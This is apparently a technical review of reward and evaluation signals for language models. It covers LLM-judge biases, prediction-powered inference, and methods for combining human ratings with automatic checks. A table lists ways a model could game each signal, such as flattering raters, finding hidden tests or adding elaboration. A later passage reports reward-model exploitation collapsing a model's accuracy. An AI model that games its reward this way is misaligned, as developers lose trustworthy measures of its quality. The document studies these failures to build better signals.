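Subtracting the points a judge adds for length would correct length bias, but the judge's choices alone don't show how many points to subtract. Suppose a judge chooses a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point. At least three explanations fit this rate. The answers might be equally good, with the judge adding a point for length. The long answer might be better by a point, with the judge unbiased. Or the short answer might be better by a point, with the judge adding two for length.

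Xu and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains however many comparisons a developer collects. If $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ its length and $c$ the judge's bias per unit of length, the score depends only on the sum

$$\theta_i + c\,x_i = (\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (c-\delta)\,x_i$$

for any value of $\delta$. Raising the quality estimate for long answers and lowering the estimated bias by a matching amount therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. In their tests, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$. The usual statistical correction produces an estimate only because it assumes in advance that length and quality are unrelated.

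The correction worked well when that assumption held. The researchers had assigned elaboration to their answers independently of quality, and correcting for it helped five biased but competent judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers in each set of 30. The correction also helped on LLMBar, a test containing worse answers designed to look attractive.

On SummEval (summaries) and Nectar (chatbot answers), where length correlated with quality, the correction removed real differences and made the rankings worse. The correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and began to do harm at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It can also make an unbiased judge less accurate. In one simulation, it reduced the share of the best answers found from 86% to 79%.

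A developer can find out which situation applies by checking whether the correction improves agreement with a few trusted human labels. The developer can also have the judge score the same content written at two lengths, so that any difference in score must come from the judge's bias. Comparing more ordinary answers will not show which situation applies.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when they told judges to ignore citations. Judges had chosen a slightly weaker answer because it had citations as much as 50.5% of the time, and stricter instructions reduced this to zero. But the instructions also made judges declare ties between answers of clearly different quality. In the main test of this, two human annotators had both preferred the answer without citations in 91 of 100 pairs. The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a developer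 who tested only for correctness would miss the problem. Rewriting both answers in a common format before comparing them avoided the problem almost entirely.

### Errors that judges share with people

Language models used as judges have usually been trained with RLHF, and reward models learn directly from preference labels. If raters tend to prefer flattering answers, both can learn the same preference. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models sometimes favour agreement with false beliefs, which is consistent with this.

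Agreement with human raters can't rule out shared errors, because shared errors increase agreement. Suppose raters and an AI judge each choose the worse of two answers 20% of the time. They agree on 68% of pairs if their mistakes are independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and on every pair if the judge has learned exactly the same mistakes. A developer who picked the judge with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that copies the raters' mistakes, which adds nothing to their labels.

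AI judges may also share errors with one another. In Tiwari's study, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.531, well above either judge's correlation with people. A panel of judges may therefore provide less independent evidence than its size suggests. Tiwari also cites earlier work that found systematic biases in both people and AI judges, but similar biases don't prove that the judges learned theirs from human labels. A judge's preference for citations, for example, could have come from ordinary text.

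### Good average agreement, poor selection

An AI judge whose scores agree reasonably well with reference scores may still be bad at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. But using them to pick an answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

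Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge that gives higher scores on the first group will agree with the reference scores even if it can't identify the best answer to a given prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27.

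GPT-5 also gave the same score to two answers in 67% of comparisons. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge scores all four the same, the choice among them is random, and the chosen answer has an expected true score of about 0.74.

GPT-5 achieved 61.2% of the possible gain when it compared two answers directly, up from 21.1% when it scored them separately. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made them easy to judge, and the improvement was less reliable with four answers to choose from. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5 could often identify the better answer even when its separate scores were tied.

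Landesberg studied only the selection of finished answers, but training on preferences also depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt. A developer choosing a judge for training should therefore measure its accuracy on such answers, ideally ones written by the model in training.

### How the signals compare

Rule-based checks are more repeatable than people and, at least in maths, rarely accept a wrong answer. The evidence doesn't support an equally strong claim for AI judges.

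| Signal | What it measures | Typical error | Same over time? | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Which answer a rater prefers | Reversals on close pairs, shared tastes such as flattery | No, raters waver and change their minds | Flatter raters or hide mistakes |
| Match with a known answer | Whether the final answer is right | Rejects correct answers in unexpected formats | Yes, but memorised answers can inflate results | Recall or guess the answer |
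| Unit tests | Whether code does what the tests require | Rejects valid fixes, accepts incomplete ones | Yes under fixed conditions, but memorised solutions can inflate results | Find the hidden tests or copy a published fix |
| Reward model | A prediction of what raters would choose | Repeats biases in its labels, misjudges unusual answers | Its scores are fixed, but its labels go out of date | Write answers that it overrates |
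| AI judge | How well an answer meets written criteria | Favours a position, elaboration or citations, gives too many ties | Partly, verdicts can vary between runs and model versions | Add elaboration, formatting or citations |
| User votes | Whether a user liked an answer | Only some users vote, and pleasing answers can beat accurate ones | No, users and their tastes change | Flatter users or target those who are easy to influence |

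## What theory says a second signal can add

Two flawed signals can be more accurate together than either is alone, because averaging cancels part of their errors. The gain depends on how often the two go wrong in the same way, and a biased second signal can make the result worse.

### The best weighted average

Suppose a rater's score for an answer equals its true quality plus an error with variance 1, and an automatic score equals the true quality plus an error with variance 0.5. Both errors average zero, so neither signal is biased. A developer gives the rater's score a weight of $w$ and the automatic score a weight of $1-w$. Writing $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the variances and $\rho$ for the correlation between the errors, the combined error has variance

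$$w^2v_1 + (1-w)^2v_2 + 2w(1-w)c, \qquad c = \rho\sqrt{v_1v_2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the lowest possible variance:

$$w = \frac{v_2-c}{v_1+v_2-2c} \qquad\qquad V = \frac{v_1v_2-c^2}{v_1+v_2-2c}$$

If the errors are independent, the rater's score gets a third of the weight and the variance falls to 0.33, the same variance as the average of three independent ratings.

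With an error correlation of 0.5, the best weighting gives a variance of 0.47, hardly better than the 0.50 of the automatic score alone, and the rater's weight drops to 0.18. Weighting the two equally gives 0.55, which is worse than ignoring the rater. At a correlation of 0.71, the rater's best weight is zero. Above that it becomes negative, because the formula uses the rater's score to estimate the shared error and subtract it. Few developers will know the correlation well enough to risk a negative weight.

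### How much shared errors cost

Researchers have measured correlated errors in panels of AI judges. If $n$ judges are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

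In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt did. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Its ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, even when their verdict was unanimous.

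These correlations are between judges. A developer adding a judge to human ratings needs to know how the judge's errors correlate with the raters' errors. Estimating that requires a third, more trustworthy measure of quality, because the judge and the raters can agree by making the same errors.

### When the second signal is biased

Suppose the automatic score is also too high by a constant $b$ for flattering answers. With independent errors and the weights from before, the expected squared error for such an answer is $0.33 + 0.44b^2$, compared with 1 for the rater alone. Including the automatic score increases the error once $b$ exceeds 1.22, and at $b=2$ the error reaches 2.11.

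A developer who knew the size of the bias but not its direction could treat $b^2$ as extra variance. At $b=2$, this reduces the automatic score's weight from 0.67 to 0.18 and gives an error of 0.82, so the score helps a little again. A developer who also knew the direction could subtract the bias.

A small bias matters more when the developer averages over many answers, because averaging shrinks random errors but not the bias. Over 100 flattering answers, the rater's average has an expected squared error of 0.01. Adding an automatic score with a bias of 0.5, using the original weights, raises this to 0.11. With those weights, the score helps only if its bias is below 0.12.

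In preference training, where only score gaps matter, the dangerous biases are those that apply to some answers and not others.

Xu and colleagues tested how reliably trusted labels show whether a correction for such a bias is safe. With at least ten labels, their check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, but they say the failure rate could still be as high as 6% given their sample.

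### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses trusted labels to estimate the judge's average error directly. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would find acceptable:

1. An AI judge scores all $N = 10{,}000$ answers and accepts 80% of them.
2. People label a random sample of $n = 200$ and accept 140, or 70%.
3. The developer looks up the judge's verdicts on those same 200 answers. It accepted 162, or 81%, so it was too generous by 11 percentage points.
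4. Subtracting 11 points from the judge's overall 80% gives an estimate of 69%.

The same calculation can start from the human average. The judge accepted 81% of the sample but only 80% of all answers, so the sample was probably slightly better than usual, and the human average should come down a little. In symbols,

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

where $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average human label, and $\bar{f}_n$ and $\bar{f}_N$ are the judge's averages on the labelled answers and on all answers. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased even if the judge is biased, and the best $\lambda$ never gives a higher variance than the human labels alone.

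With the best $\lambda$, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{s^2(1-r^2)}{n} + \frac{r^2s^2}{N}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the human labels and $r$ is their correlation with the automatic score. The score can predict a share $r^2$ of this variance. That share averages out over all $N$ items, while the rest averages out over only the $n$ labelled items.

When $N$ is large, the first term dominates and the developer needs $1-r^2$ times the usual number of labels. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 49% at $r=0.7$, 25% at $r=0.5$ and only 9% at $r=0.3$.

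*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the method to product search, using 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 that Claude 3 Sonnet had judged. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have achieved alone. Using only 3,000 model-judged queries gave nearly the same result, as the formula predicts, because its second term is already tiny at that size.

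A developer can also solve the formula for $n$ to plan how many labels to collect, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides tools for this. Suppose the target is a standard error of two percentage points on a share near 50%. That takes 625 labels without a judge. A judge with $r=0.7$ reduces the number to about 460 if it scores 1,000 items, 329 if it scores 10,000, and 319 if it scores an unlimited number.

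PPI corrects an average but doesn't correct individual scores. Subtracting 11 points from every answer's score wouldn't change the answers' ranking, so training would still reward the same ones. The method therefore helps a developer judge whether a trained model is good, but does much less to improve the reward signal.

A judge that is poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt can still be useful for estimating an average. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 had an overall correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which would reduce the number of labels needed by about 22%.

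### Where the correction breaks down

The guarantee that PPI never does worse than the labels alone assumes the best $\lambda$, which the developer has to estimate from the same few labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 15 human labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth adding if its $r^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. GPT-5's $r^2$ of 0.22 is just above the lower threshold.

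Adding more automatic scores can also make estimates worse in small samples if the scores are accurate on some kinds of items and inaccurate on others, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). The paper proposes using the scores selectively.

The choice of items to label matters even more. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that every method, including the plain average of the human labels, gives biased results when an item's chance of being labeled depends on what its label would have been. Thumbs-up votes have this problem, because users who loved or hated an answer are probably the most likely to vote. The paper also warns against using the same labels to train the judge and to correct it, because the judge will look more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere and the confidence interval will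 be too narrow.

The correction still matters when the judge and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, false positives from tests on raw judge scores were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect" by many of the usual measures. A plausible reason is that such scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

### Modelling the judge's error rates

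An older approach comes from epidemiology, where tests for a disease also make mistakes. The developer uses the labelled items to estimate how often the judge accepts a good answer ($q_1$) and how often it rejects a bad one ($q_0$). If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978, gives the true share as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge in the chatbot example accepted 139 of the 140 good answers and 23 of the 60 bad ones. Then $q_1$ is 0.993, $q_0$ is 0.617, and the estimate is 68.4%.

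| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80.0% | 0.4, but with a large bias |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | 3.2 |
| PPI with $\lambda = 1$ | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| PPI with the best $\lambda$ (0.83) | 69.2% | 2.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 68.4% | 3.2 |

Rogan-Gladen does no better here than ignoring the judge. When the error rates come from the same labelled items, it is identical to the PPI formula with $\lambda = 1/J$, where $J = q_0+q_1-1$. In this example $1/J$ is 1.64, about twice the best value, so the method overcorrects for the difference between the sample and the full set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that with yes-or-no labels the tuned version is as precise as any method of this general kind.

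A developer might measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for the next model, whereas PPI needs new labels each time. But reuse works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the judge rejects 65% of wrong answers from either. It accepts 65% of the first model's right answers but 70% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more fluently. With error rates measured on the first model, the second appears to be right 70% of the time. The formula divides by $J$, which is only 0.3, so a three-point difference in the judge's overall acceptance rate becomes a ten-point difference in estimated accuracy.

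Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure with real models. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Sharing error rates between the two models there could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing error rates, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

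Error rates also let a developer use knowledge about the judge that PPI ignores. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the error rates to a plausible range based on the labelled data. This adds a small bias but lowers the variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

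### The factor-of-two limit

Labs most need cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. If the judge's answers are the answer key, a stronger model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can completely reverse a ranking of models that are all better than the judge.

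Human labels can correct the bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels the judge can save. Suppose the judge is right on at least half the items, but on no more items than the evaluated model gets right. Then $r^2$ is at most 0.5, so no unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts can save more than half the labels.

A judge that approved everything would be right with frequency $b$, since the model succeeds that often. A judge that is no more accurate must therefore be wrong in at least half of its rejections. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the most useful judge under this condition rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones.

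Applying Dorner and colleagues' correlation formula to that judge gives $r^2 = 0.44$, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. For a model with success rate $b$, this factor is at most $2b$. It is therefore at most 1.4 for a model that succeeds 70% of the time, and approaches 2 only when the model is nearly perfect.

The researchers also calculated the possible savings factor on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover, such as GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat.

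The theorem's condition may not hold for newer judges, or for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four. In the chatbot example, the limit of two didn't apply because the judge agreed with people on 88% of answers while the model succeeded on only 70%, but the saving was still only about half.

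The theorem often doesn't apply to comparisons between two similar models either, because each model wins about half the time and a decent judge is right more often than that. The judge can still save few human labels. If its errors are balanced between the two models, $r$ is $2a-1$, where $a$ is its rate of agreement with people. Halving the number of labels requires about 85% agreement. A judge that agreed with people 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another, would save only 21% of the labels.

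### Unstable labels in the correction

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If raters lean towards flattering answers, PPI replaces the judge's bias with the raters' bias. The result can be worse than the judge's raw scores if the judge was less susceptible to flattery.

Even random labeling errors can bias the estimate. Suppose people would accept 70% of answers on careful reflection, but a random 15% of their labels are reversed. The labels then show an average acceptance rate of 64%, and PPI estimates 64% with a misleadingly narrow interval. The errors also make the judge less useful by weakening its correlation with the labels. When half the answers are acceptable, a 15% flip rate reduces a correlation of 0.7 to 0.49, and the share of labels saved falls from about a half to a quarter. On a numerical scale, errors that average zero don't bias the mean, but they still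 weaken the correlation.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose using an expert's rulings to correct ordinary human labels, then using the corrected labels to correct automatic scores. In their simulations, an automatic system scores 50,000 items, two people label a random tenth of them, and an expert rules on up to a quarter of that tenth. If the expert rules on one in four of the labeled items, each error found counts four times, to account for similar errors among the labeled items the expert didn't see.

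Adding the ordinary labels to the expert's rulings reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the rulings alone, when those labels contained useful information. The expert can concentrate on items where the two raters disagree, but some items where they agree must also have a chance of selection, since both raters may have made the same mistake.

Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever the expert procedure would decide. That suits questions such as whether a comment is abusive under a written policy. Matters of taste may have no expert, and the nearest equivalent is perhaps the verdict the same rater would give with more time and information. The mathematics would work equally well with either, so the developer still has to decide whose judgment the correction should aim for.

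### Telling drift in raters from change in the model

Human labels also go out of date. Divekar warns that the correction can fail if the labelled items differ from the rest, for instance because time has passed. Labels collected in January reflect the raters and the model at that time, so if scores are higher in June, either could have changed.

Repeated anchor items can separate changes in how raters score from changes in the answers themselves. In every rating session, the developer mixes a fixed set of stored prompts and answers in with the new answers. Because the stored text never changes, a change in its average score beyond sampling error must come from the raters or the conditions under which they rate.

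| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's answers | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
| Anchor items | 5.5 | 5.8 | +0.3 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

In this example, raters have become more generous by 0.3 points and the model has improved by only 0.1. The estimate of improvement is uncertain because it combines four averages. If each average has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2, and the true improvement could easily be zero. The error would be smaller if the same people rated the same anchors both times, because their personal scoring habits would partly cancel.

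Having people rate the same anchor items over time would separate wavering from drift. People who waver around a fixed view change individual answers but leave the average about the same, while drift moves the average. If new raters shift the average but returning raters don't, the change comes from who is in the pool rather than from individuals changing their views. A developer can also run an AI judge on the anchors to detect changes between versions of the judge.

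The subtraction assumes that raters' standards have moved equally for both sets of answers. If people have tired of flattery, and the anchors contain less of it than the new answers, part of their change in taste will look like a decline in the model. Old anchors may also start to look poor beside better new answers. A shift in the anchors' ratings could come from a real change of mind, new instructions or fatigue, and the shift alone doesn't show which. The developer would also have to keep the anchors out of the training data, or the model could learn those particular answers.

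### Measuring a quantity and weighing it

Every formula in this section for combining or correcting signals assumes that the signals estimate the same thing. The best weight then depends only on the sizes and correlations of their errors. When two signals measure different things, such as whether code works and whether a person can read it, error variances don't determine how much each should count.

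In the kidney study, the facts about each patient included the years of life they would gain and the years they had already waited. Suppose one patient would gain 12 years and another would gain 8 but has waited 6 years longer. Doctors can estimate the years gained from records of past transplants, and combining methods might give better estimates than any single method.

The choice also depends on how many years of life a year of waiting should count for. The first patient gets the kidney if that weight is below two-thirds, and the second does if it is above. More transplant records would make the estimates of 12 and 8 more precise, but they would not help set the weight, which has to come from people's judgments, including the unstable ones. Participants in the study saw every number and still departed from their usual choice up to 20% of the time on the hardest pairs.

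## Experiments that combine ratings with other signals

A developer who wants a chatbot to be both pleasant and correct has to decide how much each counts. In training, researchers have combined signals for the two qualities by adding them together, giving one priority over the other, switching between them by task, and holding votes. Results vary greatly with the method, even when the signals are the same.

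### Adding the scores together

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that adds the results of automatic checks to a reward model's score. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the total is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from ArmoRM, a public reward model, and each $a_i$ is the result of one check. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and all the weights $w_i$ to 1.

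A language model called the router first reads the request and selects the checks to apply. The factuality check finds the claims where two answers differ, gathers evidence about them, and scores each answer 0 or 1. Checking only the differences saves a lot of searching. The instruction check finds requirements that code can test, such as a word limit, writes a short program for each, and scores the answer by the share of requirements it meets.

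The researchers tested RewardAgent on three sets of paired answers, where the task is to pick the better answer in each pair. With GPT-4o mini running the checks, it scored 72.5% overall, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. They then replaced each check with a simple score from GPT-4o mini.

| Version | RM-Bench (facts) | JudgeBench (knowledge) | IFBench (instructions) |
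|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Factuality check replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Instruction check replaced | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Both replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

The last row averages 57.7%, hardly better than ArmoRM alone. Adding a second model's judgment therefore improved the average by almost nothing, while having the same model look for evidence and run code improved it by about 15 points. In the table, each check helps mainly on the tests that measure what it checks. The researchers created IFBench themselves and defined its better answers as the ones that meet every requirement.

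Searching the web for evidence, instead of relying on GPT-4o mini's existing knowledge, lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%. Most of the loss was on JudgeBench, where the score fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material. The checks can also lose their benefit when a weaker model runs them. When built on Llama 3 8B, the full system scored 52.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 55.5% when Llama's direct judgment replaced both checks.

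### The scale problem

Adding a correctness score to a preference score can still give a wrong answer the higher total. Suppose a wrong but well-written answer has a preference score of 2.0 and a right but clumsy one has 0.5. If being correct earns one point, the right answer rises to 1.5 and still has the lower total. Correctness would have to earn more than 1.5 points for the right answer to come out ahead, and more for pairs whose preference scores are further apart.

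Rater instability also affects whether the bonus is large enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.5 means raters choose the wrong answer about 82% of the time. If random errors flip 15% of their labels, the recorded share falls to 72% and the reward model learns a gap of only 0.96. The one-point bonus is then just enough for the right answer to win. If the developer later paid for cleaner ratings but kept the same weights, the gap would return to 1.5 and the wrong answer would win again. A weight that works well with one group of raters may therefore fail with a more careful group.

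### Letting correctness come first

Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by using the reward model only to rank answers that got the same verdict from an automatic check. Their method, called HERO, has the model write several answers to a maths problem and splits them into those the check accepts and those it rejects. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes $u=0$ and the highest becomes $u=1$. The reward is then

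$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the check rejects the answer} \\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the check accepts it} \end{cases}$$

For problems that are easy to check, the researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05. Rejected answers then score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Here is the earlier example with one more answer of each kind.

| Answer | Preference score | Plus one point if right | HERO |
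|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well written | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, badly written | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.05 |
| Right, clumsy | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Right, very clumsy | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The well-written wrong answer ranks first under addition, but under HERO it scores 0.9 points below the worse of the two right answers. Doubling or halving all the preference scores would not change the last column, so HERO depends much less on how far noisy ratings have shrunk the gaps between those scores.

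The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 2,000 easily checked problems. They tested it on four sets of problems that a program can mark and on HardVerify-Math, the 250 hard-to-mark problems from their audit of checkers. For HardVerify-Math, GPT-4o compared each response with the known answer.

| Reward used in training | Four checkable tests (average) | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
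| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Automatic check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best weighted mix of the two | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted mixes gave the check 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight, and even the best mix scored barely higher than the check alone. The same two signals did much better when correctness had priority. HERO also gives extra weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely, but without that step it still scored 60.8 and 69.4.

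The size of the HardVerify-Math gain may depend on the training problems and the model. After training on hard-to-check problems, the same model scored 59.0 on that test with HERO and 59.2 with the reward model alone. A second model, trained on easy-to-check problems, scored lower there with HERO than with the check alone (28.4 against 31.6), although its average on the checkable tests was higher with HERO.

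Because the check takes priority over the reward model, the reward model cannot fully correct the check's mistakes. The best rule-based checker in Tao and colleagues' audit rejected nearly a third of correct answers on difficult formats. HERO scores a wrongly rejected answer at most 0.05, however highly the reward model rates it. The reward model can still rank that answer above other rejected answers, which may be why ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones.

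When the check rejects every answer, training can rely only on the reward model's ranking. That ranking is usually good, but it was close to random in about 14% of groups containing both right and wrong answers. If the training algorithm divides rewards by their spread, as the standard version does, a wrong ranking can also produce full-sized updates in the wrong direction, despite HERO's narrow reward range.

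Relying on the reward model alone was much riskier. On hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps. Accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The main results list 79.6% on this test for the same kind of training. That figure presumably comes from before the collapse, so the comparison with HERO overstates how well the reward model works alone.

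This reward model was trained on answers to maths problems with known solutions, not on people's preferences. HERO is therefore good evidence about how to combine two signals, but it doesn't show how well the method works when one signal comes from inconsistent raters.

### Switching by type of task

In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) describe HARMO, a system for training models that handle both images and text. HARMO takes its main signal for each question from a rule-based check if the question has a known answer and from a reward model if it is open-ended, so pleasant writing can't outweigh a wrong answer to a maths problem.

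Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.3% on three maths tests. Training with the reward model alone raised the average to 42.3%, while switching between the signals instead raised it to 45.1%. The 45.1% run also rewarded correct formatting, and without that reward the average was 44.4%.

The added check has a strong advantage on these tests, because maths questions have known answers and about three-quarters of the training examples did too. On two broader tests of academic knowledge, the reward model alone and the combination gave almost the same results. The main comparison also has no run with the check alone, so we can't tell from it how much the reward model contributed. Replacing the reward model with a much simpler measure, the similarity between an answer and a reference text, gave 43.8% on maths.

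Switching doesn't remove the scale problem entirely. HARMO subtracts the average reward for each question but doesn't divide by the spread. If the check gives 0 or 1 while the reward model's scores range over ten points, open-ended questions will cause much larger updates than maths questions unless the developer rescales the scores.

A new signal can also have side effects. Gulhane and Indurthi's model began writing answers that were too short, so they added a penalty for wrong answers shorter than the shortest right one. The penalty raised the model's score on one maths test from 41.9% to 44.5% but lowered its score on another from 25.9% to 24.1%.

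### Voting

A vote discards the size of each score, so the scores don't need a common scale. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty et al., 2026) applies this to models that generate images. Four automatic scorers each compare the same two images, and the majority result becomes the preference label for DPO. Two of them, HPS and PickScore, predict people's preferences. The third, CLIP, measures how well the image matches the request, and the fourth rates its appearance.

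The table gives the share of prompts on which each trained model beat Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model before training, according to each scorer.

| Source of the labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 89.9 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of rescaled scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

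Training on HPS alone produced images that scored well on HPS but badly on appearance. Rescaling the scores before adding them improved all four results, as we would expect if differences in scale were causing trouble. Voting did better still, especially on CLIP.

These results call for caution because the same four scorers supplied the labels and judged the images, so the main evidence doesn't show that people would prefer the images. The training also seems erratic, since a model trained on PickScore alone won only 43.8% of the time according to PickScore. Besides using the vote, the method regularly replaces the starting model in the DPO formula with the latest version, which lets the model move further from where it started. With the vote alone, the average win rate across the four scorers was 56%, below the 59% for ordinary DPO on people's own choices.

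Tamboli and colleagues argue that voting gives a clear direction when two scorers disagree and their updates would otherwise cancel. But under their formula, one vote each way also adds up to zero, as does a two-two split among four scorers, so the pair being scored has no effect on training.

Giving every signal one vote causes a more serious problem for chatbots. If three signals reward style and one checks facts, a well-written wrong answer beats a correct but less well-written one three to one. Weighted votes, which the paper allows, could prevent this, but then the developer has to choose weights again.

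### Adding an objective to DPO

DPO has no separate reward score that a developer could add another signal to. An earlier approach, MODPO, changes the strength of each preference update according to how the two answers score on the extra objective. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) shows that this can weaken a preference label but can't reverse it. Each update either makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one or does almost nothing, however strongly the extra objective favours the rejected answer.

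Their alternative, UPO, keeps the preference loss unchanged and adds a second term that trains the model to imitate answers from the dataset. The term weights each answer by $e^{\alpha A/\beta}$, where $A$ is how far its extra reward exceeds the reward expected for that prompt. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 1, an answer 0.5 points better than expected gets a weight of 1.65, and one 0.5 points worse gets 0.61. A rejected answer can therefore get more weight if it is safer or easier to read.

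The extra reward was weighted 95% on safety, as judged by an automatic classifier, and 5% on readability. Human choices in the training data often conflicted with these measures. People chose the less readable answer in 54.1% of pairs and the answer the classifier rated less safe in 22.2%.

The researchers trained five models with between 1.4 and 13 billion parameters, with KTO, a relative of DPO, as the base method. On the most unsafe 10% of test prompts, they counted how often a model's answer scored worse on a category of harm than the dataset's chosen answer. The rate was 45.7% with KTO alone and 28.2% with UPO. Average reading level fell from grade 9.1 to grade 7.5.

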